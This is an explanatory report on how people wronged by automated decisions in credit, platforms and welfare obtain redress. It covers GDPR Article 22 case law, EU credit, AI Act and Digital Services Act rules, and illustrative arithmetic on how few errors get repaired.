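# Fast redress for people harmed by automated decisions

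## From a wrong automated decision to a repaired one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely settles, without a human weighing the case. Lenders use them to grant or refuse loans, online platforms to suspend accounts, and public agencies to claim debts and stop benefits. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the harm is the money, time, opportunity or peace of mind that people lose as a result. Redress means correcting the wrong decision, compensating the person for its effects, or both. A person can seek it by asking a human to look again, appealing within the organisation, going to an independent dispute body or an ombudsman (a free complaints body that investigates cases itself), suing in a small-claims court, or applying to a compensation fund.

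Calls for fast redress are several years old. In *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022) argued for a right to swiftly contest or rectify an AI-enabled decision, because users mostly had no way to do so.

### One refused loan, seven steps

Suppose a woman in an EU country applies online for a €6,000 loan to replace her car. The lender's software scores her application below the lender's cut-off and refuses it within a minute. The score is low because a credit database shows that a debt collector opened an account against her last year, but the debt belongs to someone else with a similar name. To get the decision repaired, she needs seven things: notice that software made the decision, an explanation, a way to complain, evidence, a review, a remedy and, if the same mistake is affecting other people, a correction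 of the system.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a decision can be wrong. A loan decision is normatively correct if it grants the loan to an applicant who would repay it or refuses one who would not. When the decision is made, nobody knows whether she would repay, so the lender uses her data x to estimate the probability of repayment, p(x), and lends if the estimate is above a threshold τ. The decision is epistemically correct if it is the one the lender would make with her true data and the true probability. The actual decision depends on an estimated model and the data the lender holds, either of which can be inaccurate.

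If τ is 0.9, the lender refuses an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, even though most such applicants would repay. The lender has accepted the risk of refusing people who would have repaid, so a reviewer applying its policy would uphold the refusal. The woman's case is different because she clears the threshold on her real record. In the calculations below, a decision is wrong if a fully informed reviewer, applying the law and the organisation's own rules, would reverse it.

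The European Union's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires lenders to tell applicants without delay that they have been rejected. If software assessed the applicant, the lender must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. It is too early for results, because Member States have had to apply these rules only since 20 November 2026, a date the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported when the directive came out.

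Elsewhere, notice is less consistent. *AI and automation* (Leslie, 2024) describes a December 2023 roundtable held by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity. Many of the lawyers and campaigners there had worked with people who could not find out what part automation had played in the decision against them.

The woman can also demand an explanation. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested how much explanations help people catch mistakes. They showed 8,860 UK adults five hypothetical credit decisions, three of them wrong refusals, and paid them for correct answers. One refusal was based on a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have, much as in the woman's case. Of the participants whose explanation listed the available data, 92% challenged it. Errors of logic were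 harder to spot, with 77% challenging a refusal that relied on a single feature and 51% challenging one that left out a relevant feature, an income of £280,000.

Fuller explanations made the logic errors even harder to notice. Among participants who also saw each feature's weight and the algorithm's exact rule, the two rates were about 59% and 31%, yet these participants felt more confident that they could challenge a decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Real applicants may well do worse than the participants. They know their own affairs better than participants know an invented profile, but nobody warns them that the algorithm may err or pays them for noticing.

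An explanation can also mislead her. "Pay off your outstanding debts and apply again" is an example of what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on what an applicant can change about herself to be approved, assuming the refusal was correct. This applicant has no such debt, so she has to contest the decision. She may have to complain to two firms, because the lender made the decision but the database provider holds the false entry. The European Union requires a separate complaint procedure for the contents of credit databases.

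Many wronged people never complain. The health-policy organisation KFF reports that consumers appealed about 1% of the in-network claims that American marketplace health insurers denied in 2023. Many of those denials were presumably correct, and humans made some of them, so the figure is only a rough indication of how few wronged people complain.

A complaint needs evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds that should persuade an organisation that follows its own standards. The simplest is incorrect data, which is what the woman has. The second is a relevant fact that was left out of the model, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job, which can also be enough. The third is disagreement between models. If several models that the data support equally well give different answers about the same person, the refusal depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model. An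 applicant can hardly show this without the lender's help. The standard tools for explaining a model provide weaker evidence, because they show at most that the model makes errors in cases similar to the woman's.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a related point about people who are told "your risk score was 0.73" and cannot check it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Among challengers with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference, with 94% winning after a detailed explanation and 94% after none. The figures cannot show that access to evidence causes success, because eleven cases is very few, Stewart coded all the cases alone, and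 strong cases probably attract both good lawyers and court orders for disclosure. They do fit the view that a challenge without evidence usually fails before anyone asks whether the decision was right.

The decision then needs human review, which means reconsideration by a person who has the authority and the information to change it. The information matters as much as the authority, because a reviewer who sees only the score and the same false database entry will confirm the refusal. The consumer credit directive gives the woman a right to express her point of view and request such a review, alongside the more general right in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the lender still refuses, the directive's text, as published by the Council of the European Union, also provides for access to "adequate, prompt and effective" dispute resolution outside court.

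### Three remedies

If the reviewer agrees with her, the lender can reverse the decision, compensate her for her loss, or change the system, and each of these fixes a different problem.

Reversing a decision addresses the harm still to come, for example by giving the woman her loan or restarting someone's benefit. It does not make up for the two months she spent without a car, or the extra interest on a costlier loan she took in the meantime. Payment can cover these losses and roughly compensate for distress. But payment alone leaves the false entry in the database, where the next lender will find it. Changing the system protects future applicants, though it helps past ones only if the organisation also reviews its old decisions.

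Organisations often grant redress to individuals but withhold changes to the system, or the reverse. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Pi, Lichner and colleagues followed 43 disputes over AI systems. The state of Arkansas restored benefits to individual people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut, but it resisted an audit of the algorithm and abandoned it only after lawsuits and public outcry. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. Britain did both in 2020, when it withdrew an algorithm that had set school-leavers' grades and corrected the grades within the year. Pi and colleagues attribute the speed to obvious harm, a clear culprit and a cheap alternative that was already available.

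Settling individual cases can keep a faulty system in use. Leslie notes that many people who threaten a public authority with legal action have their own problem resolved before the case reaches court. No judge then examines the system, and it goes on making decisions about everyone else.

### Why a lawsuit fits badly

The sums at stake are small, and a claim is financially worth bringing only if the chance of winning times the loss exceeds the cost of suing. If the woman lost €400 and has a 60% chance of winning (invented figures again), her claim is worth €240, less than a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost. People who depend on the body that wronged them have another reason not to bring a claim, which Leslie reports particularly in immigration and welfare cases.

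The cause is also hidden. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their Medicaid care budgets, the state claimed that its budgeting formula was a trade secret. A court can order disclosure, but usually only once a lawsuit is under way, and the process takes months or years. Well-funded litigants get through it, but someone with a €400 loss is not in a position to. In Stewart's collection, government agencies and large public-interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their completed cases.

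Several firms may be responsible at once. The woman's refusal involved a lender, a database provider and perhaps a software supplier, and each can blame the others. Pi and colleagues describe a real case involving Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this argument, but the case was still unresolved when the paper was written. Air Canada went further and argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", but the misled customer still received compensation.

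There is some evidence that knowing who is responsible for a harm is not enough to secure redress either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database of AI failures. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. The database relies on media reports and defines a "response" as a public acknowledgement, so this is only weak evidence about compensation.

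Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to end in negotiation between the person and the organisation, which seems right for small losses. The practical issue is how many wronged people gain anything from negotiating.

### The arithmetic of loss

Some people drop out at every step, and the losses multiply:

people repaired = decisions × error rate × share who learn of the error × share of those who complain × share who win × share of wins carried out

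The numbers below are invented, and assume one decision per person.

| Stage | Share who reach it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | – | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2% | 20,000 |
| Learn of the error | 50% | 10,000 |
| Complain | 10% | 1,000 |
| Win | 60% | 600 |
| Organisation carries out the ruling | 80% | 480 |

Of the 20,000 people wronged, 480 (2.4%) get their decision repaired. The share of people who get through each step doesn't look very low, except perhaps the 10% who complain.

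Improvements late in the chain cannot do much here, because only 1,000 people, or 5% of those wronged, complained. Even with perfect reviewers and perfect compliance, only those 1,000 would get repair. With the same imperfect reviewers, 960 people would get repair if the share who complain doubled, or if everyone were told about the error. Doing both would raise the number to 1,920.

In practice, the shares would not stay constant. An easier complaint form may attract people with weaker evidence, and a large increase in cases may tire the reviewers. People with large losses are probably more likely to complain. If so, the 480 account for more than 2.4% of the total harm.

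One complaint can lead to repair for everyone affected by a systemic fault, a defect that produces the same kind of wrong decision for many people, such as matching debts to the wrong name. Suppose such a fault caused all 20,000 errors. If one complaint exposes it and the organisation reopens every affected decision, repair also reaches the 19,000 people who never complained.

### What to measure

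Comparing routes requires several measures. To show how the measures differ, suppose 1,000 people who received correct decisions also complain, and the reviewers rightly reject all their complaints.

- Error rate is the share of all of a system's decisions that are wrong: 2% in the example.
- Take-up rate is the share of wronged people who use a route: 1,000 of 20,000, or 5%.
- Overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer finds wrong: 600 of 2,000, or 30%. It is a long way from the error rate, because reviewers see only what people choose to contest.
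- Accuracy of review is the share of reviewed decisions on which the reviewer reaches the right answer: 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. A reviewer can fail by upholding a wrong decision or by overturning a correct one.
- Implementation rate is the share of rulings for complainants that the organisation carries out: 80%.
- Cost per case is the total spent on a route divided by the number of cases it closes. The complainant's own share needs a separate figure, since it affects take-up.
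- Time to outcome runs from the complaint to the ruling.

Time to outcome is the easiest of these to improve by law, because a legislator can set a deadline for it. Repair takes longer, since it runs from the wrong decision until the person has the remedy. Suppose someone takes 40 days to learn of an error and 20 to complain, the reviewer takes 90 to rule, and the organisation takes 60 to act. Repair then takes 210 days. If a new deadline cuts the ruling to 30 days but the organisation takes 120 to act, the person still waits 210 days, even though the official statistics show that rulings take a third of the time they used to.

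Hurrying reviewers can also make them less accurate. If they recognise 50% of the wrong decisions instead of 60%, the number of people whose decisions are repaired falls from 480 to 400.

The Idaho dispute is an extreme case of a ruling that was not followed by a repair. The people who challenged the care-budget formula won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace it. Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not finished replacing the formula by 2026.

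## The right to human review under Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions software may make about people on its own, and entitles people to human review of some of them. The regulation has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 covers every sector, so it can help a driver who has lost an account or a woman who has been refused a loan. She starts by writing to the lender, which costs her nothing. If she is not satisfied with the answer, she can complain free of charge to the national data protection authority or go to court.

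### What the article says

People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case on how to read this, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), comes from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The Court set three conditions, and the article applies only if all of them hold:

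- There is a decision. The Court reads the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's finances, work, health or behaviour.
- The decision has a legal effect, such as the end of a benefit, or a similarly significant one. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

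Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition. An organisation that makes such a decision without a permitted ground breaks the law even if nobody objects. The decision is permitted only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer human intervention and let the person express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards, which the Court held must include the same rights. This matters for welfare and tax agencies, which usually act under a statute. Software may use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public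 interest laid down in law.

A lender that uses software to refuse a loan would probably rely on the contract ground in Article 22, which allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The lender must still arrange a human review if the applicant asks for one. Article 12 of the GDPR gives it one month to tell the applicant what it has done about the request, and two more if the request is complex. Article 22 sets no standard for the review and does not expressly require reasons if the reviewer confirms the refusal. It also does not provide for compensation, so anyone who wants damages has to claim them separately under Article 82.

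### When a credit score counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

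If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given her a proper explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but said that it had not made any decision. The lender had made the decision, but lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates a score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court in Wiesbaden that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU relied on this finding.

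The agency therefore needs a permitted ground of its own and owes the applicant an explanation. If the database provider in our example had calculated the woman's score instead of supplying the false entry, she could use Article 22 against the provider too.

The Court gave no figure for "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score and another refuses 60%, because its staff also look at savings and job history (invented figures). The score clearly counts as a decision at the first bank, but it is hard to say whether it does at the second, and an applicant there would need the bank's own records to argue that it does.

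Credit agencies also have trouble finding a permitted ground, since they usually have no contract with the people they score and often lack their explicit consent. A national law could authorise the scoring. Germany has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to settle this, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

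### What the organisation has to explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know why it was made. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but for years it was unclear how much information this required. The CJEU clarified this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed her credit standing as very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal of such a small contract.

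A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to check the agency's account. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could test whether the agency had really used the formula.

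The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do if they do not understand the explanation.

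I think the Court was right about most applicants, who would get nowhere with a formula.

A short explanation is harder to verify, however, and CK complained that the one she had received appeared to be false. Checking it is up to an authority or a court, which can demand the underlying records.

A company that believes explaining an automated decision would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Austrian law had generally denied access to information that would compromise a business secret, but the EU's Court of Justice found that rule incompatible with the GDPR, as the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports. A credit agency can therefore no longer withhold an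 explanation just by declaring its method secret, though a dispute about secrecy may still delay the explanation by months.

The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Whether this helps her contest the decision depends on which data the company picks. If the lender writes "Without the debt-collection account, you would have passed", the woman learns that the software used that entry, and she knows at once that it is false. The statement "With €300 more income a month, you would have passed" may be just as accurate, but it only helps her with her next application and gives her no reason to suspect an error. A lender that wants to avoid a dispute therefore has an incentive to give the explanation about income.

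A list of the data used is a better starting point for a challenge, as the experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests.

### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions. It lets an applicant ask for a person to reconsider such a decision, but she has no rights under the article if a person took a real part in making it. Organisations therefore have a reason to say that a person was involved in the original decision.

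*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

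Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the person involved in a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without any influence on it does not count as human involvement.

An authority would want to know what the reviewers saw, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software. A hypothetical reviewer who clears 400 flagged accounts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to read the file. A low rate of disagreement is weaker evidence of cursory review, since the software may usually be right.

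A wronged person can lose the protection of Article 22 when a human is genuinely involved in the decision. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes on the woman's application, sees the debt-collection account, has no reason to doubt it and refuses her. The mistake is the same as before, but the decision is no longer solely automated. She can still demand that the false entry be corrected under the GDPR's general rules. The new consumer credit directive also helps her, because its right to human assessment applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, but a job applicant in the same position has no equivalent directive.

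Article 22 also does not cover decisions whose effect is too slight, or decisions about a company rather than a person. A sole trader refused a business loan can use Article 22, but the trader's limited company generally cannot. An organisation may also argue that a score was only one of several factors, and the uncertainty over "draws strongly" matters most in those cases.

### Complaining to a data protection authority

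If the lender ignores the woman's request or sends a meaningless reply, she can complain to the data protection authority where she lives or works, or where the infringement took place. The authority can demand documents from the lender, order it to comply with her request or correct the data, ban the processing and impose a fine. It cannot award her damages, and any fine goes to the state.

The data protection authority's power to demand documents may be its most useful one for a person harmed by an automated decision. In Austria, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The supplier used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz-notizen, the authority reconstructed the process and established that no human had taken part in the rejection, which an individual would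 have had great difficulty proving.

The authority decided the case in September 2025, following complaints initiated by the privacy organisation noyb. It held that KSV1870 had made an automated decision without any permitted ground, and prohibited the agency from scoring the complainant for such decisions without consent. The prohibition covers only that person's data, so other people the agency scores would need to file their own complaints, or the agency would need to change its practice. The authority accepted that the energy supplier's automated screening was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little.

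German authorities have imposed fines in two similar cases, both about credit cards. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income, according to *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR penalties. The bank then refused to explain why, which made the rejection difficult to contest. The fine is large compared with most, ranking 301st of the 3,050 in the database.

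On 30 September 2025, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. Its interim report on penalties, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), describes how software had rejected several customers' card applications despite their good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. The authority reduced the fine because the company later made considerable efforts to improve its procedure. The fine was well over half of the €775,000 in GDPR fines that Hamburg had imposed that year.

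Both fines were for failing to explain why card applications were refused. Neither account mentions a new decision on the applications, although every customer described had good credit and the refusals look like mistakes.

Six Uber drivers went to court to get their personal data and information about how the company's systems affected matching, prices and ratings. Drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The Uber case began in 2020, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. The drivers had wanted this information to understand and challenge decisions about their work, so disclosure was a success for them, but it took about three years.

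| Case | Date of outcome | Order or finding | What the person got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Kreditbank, Berlin | May 2023 | €300,000 fine | No new decision or payment on record |
| Financial company, Hamburg | September 2025 | €492,000 fine | No new decision or payment on record; the company improved its procedure |
| KSV1870, Austria | September 2025 | Ban on scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent | Protection from further scoring; no new energy contract on record |
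| Uber and Ola information cases, Amsterdam | 2023 | Disclosure of data and information | An explanation |
| Uber deactivations, Amsterdam | 2023 | No meaningful human intervention shown for three of four drivers | A favourable finding; no reinstatement or payment in Turki's account |

Public records like these probably understate what Article 22 achieves, because they omit every case in which a lender quietly changed its mind after receiving a letter. They also omit people who gave up. They do show that a complainant can win a formal case and still not have the loan, card or contract.

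### How long it takes

The two credit cases that reached the CJEU have the clearest timelines. In one of them, OQ complained to the authority in Hesse on 18 October 2018. It rejected her complaint on 3 June 2020, more than 19 months later. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023, over five years after the complaint, and the case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden. SCHUFA says it had meanwhile erased the disputed score.

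CK did better at first but waited just as long. The Austrian authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her the information. The company went to court, which confirmed in October 2019 that it had broken the law, and that decision became final. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had sent her nothing further. She was still waiting for the information when the CJEU gave its judgment, five years and four months after her court victory. The people who challenged Idaho's care-budget formula were also left waiting after they won.

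Cases that go to the EU Court of Justice take far longer than ordinary complaints, so these figures don't represent the average, but they show how little the GDPR does to hurry an authority. A complainant can go to court if the authority has not informed her of the progress or outcome within three months. The authority can meet this deadline by sending her a progress report, and the regulation sets no general deadline for the decision itself.

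Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027, sets deadlines for cross-border cases, in which authorities from several countries have to cooperate. Investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, though the most complex cases can be extended by 12 months. Simpler cooperation procedures should finish within 12 months. Authorities can also close a case early if the company has corrected the infringement and the complainant does not object. Early closure may help someone who wants a loan reconsidered more than the 15-month deadline does.

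The new deadlines would not help with many credit complaints, because the applicant, the lender and the credit agency are often in the same country. OQ complained in Germany about a German company, and CK in Austria about an Austrian one.

Organisations such as noyb try to avoid the delays of individual cases by collecting many of them. According to datenschutz-notizen, noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to examine the credit agency CRIF. noyb evaluated more than 40,000 query records, in which CRIF had passed on over 28,000 scores, an average of more than 11 per participant. Many people did not know that anyone was scoring them. Evidence on this scale can support a complaint about the whole system, which a single applicant could hardly make.

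### Rights outside Article 22

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three special grounds for most automated decisions, although restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data. They must still tell people about significant decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result.

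The British statute also defines a solely automated decision as one in which no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. A British applicant who is wrongly refused credit keeps the right to a review, but mostly loses the argument that the lender should not have left the decision to software. That loss may be small for someone who only wants the mistake corrected.

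The EU's AI Act adds two rights that do not depend on a decision being solely automated. One, in Article 86, lets a person demand an explanation from an organisation that used certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include most credit scoring of individuals, recruitment and decisions about public benefits, so the article could help the woman whose loan officer trusted a false entry. It gives her no right to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation.

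Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe and lawful. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision but has no duty to resolve the complainant's own case, so the article is better suited to reporting a faulty system than to obtaining redress.

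The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and recruitment. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is not among those requirements, but it relies on the same list of high-risk systems, so companies could argue that a postponement also delays this right.

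### The plan to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's proposals of November 2025 also included the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment concerns the contract ground in Article 22, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. At present, the fact that a human could have decided equally well can count against a company relying on this ground. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

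Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have wavered on the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. Their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the change and left Article 22 as it was, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. By 21 May the idea had returned in a recital of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) draft, which states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The same recital describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, whereas the Commission had wanted to describe such decisions as allowed under certain conditions. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create rules on their own.

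The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). White's summary of the position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22, so the May draft remains the best indication of what the governments want for that article.

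The European Parliament has no position yet. Rudl expects one in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that campaigns for privacy, scored them all. It rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as reducing privacy and 24 as strengthening it. For the Greens, it rated 8 as reducing privacy and 25 as strengthening it. The scores reflect the site's own judgement and cover the whole package, not just Article 22, but they suggest that Parliament's position is hard to predict.

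There is a reasonable case for the change. A human could take almost any decision that software takes, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the contract ground would almost never apply. Lenders that answer online applications within a minute would then have to obtain explicit consent or employ people to do work that few applicants want done by hand. Under the change, people would still have the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. The Commission also argues that the package as a whole would provide legal certainty and save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Commissioner Michael McGrath insists that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

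Some supporters of reform think the governments have already weakened it too much. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objects that the Council is moving changes out of the law and into the recitals, leaving the interpretation to the same regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

Opponents reply that companies would find it easier to justify automation wherever there is a contract, which includes most platform work. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past disputes over workplace data. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case against the deactivated drivers, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. The study is a legal prediction by critics of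 the proposal, but it is one of the few attempts to trace the effects on real cases, since the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment.

The Austrian decision suggests that the new necessity test may make less practical difference than either side expects. Under the present wording, the authority accepted the energy supplier's automated screening as necessary for a contract, even though a human could have processed the application. KSV1870 lost because it had no contract with the consumer, and the new test would not obviously help it.

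A less prominent amendment could do more damage to redress. The Commission wants to let companies refuse people's requests for their personal data when the purpose is something other than data protection. Turki notes that an employer could then refuse a request from a worker gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Council of the EU's May draft is narrower because the company would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure, and a company could try to apply that description to someone preparing a lawsuit. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or because the person wants to check whether the processing was lawful.

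The Uber and Ola drivers obtained their information through this kind of request. If challenges without evidence usually fail, as Stewart's cases suggest, a narrower right of access would probably harm a wronged applicant more than a looser test of necessity would.

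## Appeals to the organisation that made the decision

In an internal appeal, a person asks an organisation to review its own decision. This is usually free and can be quick, because the organisation already holds the file and can change the decision without anyone else's approval. The weakness is that the organisation judges whether it made a mistake, often using the same data and rules as before.

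### An appeal under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Its appeal rules cover all but the smaller platforms. Suppose Instagram suspends the account a potter uses to sell her work, after its software flags the account for fraud. Article 17 requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. The platform must tell her what it has restricted and for how long, which facts it relied on, which law or platform rule she supposedly broke, whether software detected the problem or made the decision, and how she can contest it.

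Article 20 then gives her at least six months from the day she receives the statement to complain online, free of charge. People who reported illegal content can use the same system if the platform leaves it up. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", reverse the decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, and send a reasoned answer. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the answer, so the platform could arguably meet the "timely" requirement even if the potter lost a whole Christmas season waiting.

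Article 20 also bans platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, and requires qualified staff to supervise decisions. Software may still sort and summarise complaints and recommend outcomes. The potter cannot tell from the answer whether a person read her complaint or just accepted the software's recommendation. In the written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it checks and enforces the ban.

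### Fifty million reversals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) gave the first large totals. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, far more than through any other route in this field. The platforms had reversed almost 50 million of those decisions, or 30%.

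How the platform came to reverse its decision makes little difference to a user who gets her account back. But the 30% is poor evidence that the platforms reviewed complaints carefully. Suppose users contest 1,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. One platform employs a careful reviewer who correctly judges 90% of the wrong decisions and 90% of the right ones. Another reverses 30% of the decisions at random.

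| | Careful reviewer | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reversed (of 200) | 180 | 60 |
| Correct decisions reversed (of 800) | 80 | 240 |
| Overturn rate | 26% | 30% |

The lottery has the higher overturn rate, although it leaves 140 of the 200 wronged users without redress. A hasty second review is partly like a lottery, because many contested posts are borderline and a second model or a tired moderator will reach a different decision on some of them by chance. Restoring an ordinary post also costs a platform very little, so giving way may be cheaper than investigating.

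The platforms could have afforded careful review. Spending five minutes on each of the 165 million complaints would have taken about 4,300 full-time staff, across all the platforms, two years. The Commission's figures don't show how long the platforms spent.

The European Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so in most appeals the platform is interpreting rules it wrote. A user can argue that the software misapplied a rule, but an argument that the rule itself is bad will probably fail.

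People who want illegal content removed seem to do worse. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 for *Rights without reach* (2025). It filed 134 internal complaints after platforms declined to act on content it had reported. Arimont reports that 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The sample is small and HateAid picked the cases, so the fall may partly reflect a different mix of posts. Platforms also have a different incentive here, because they can reject a complaint by doing nothing.

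### Meta's missing text box

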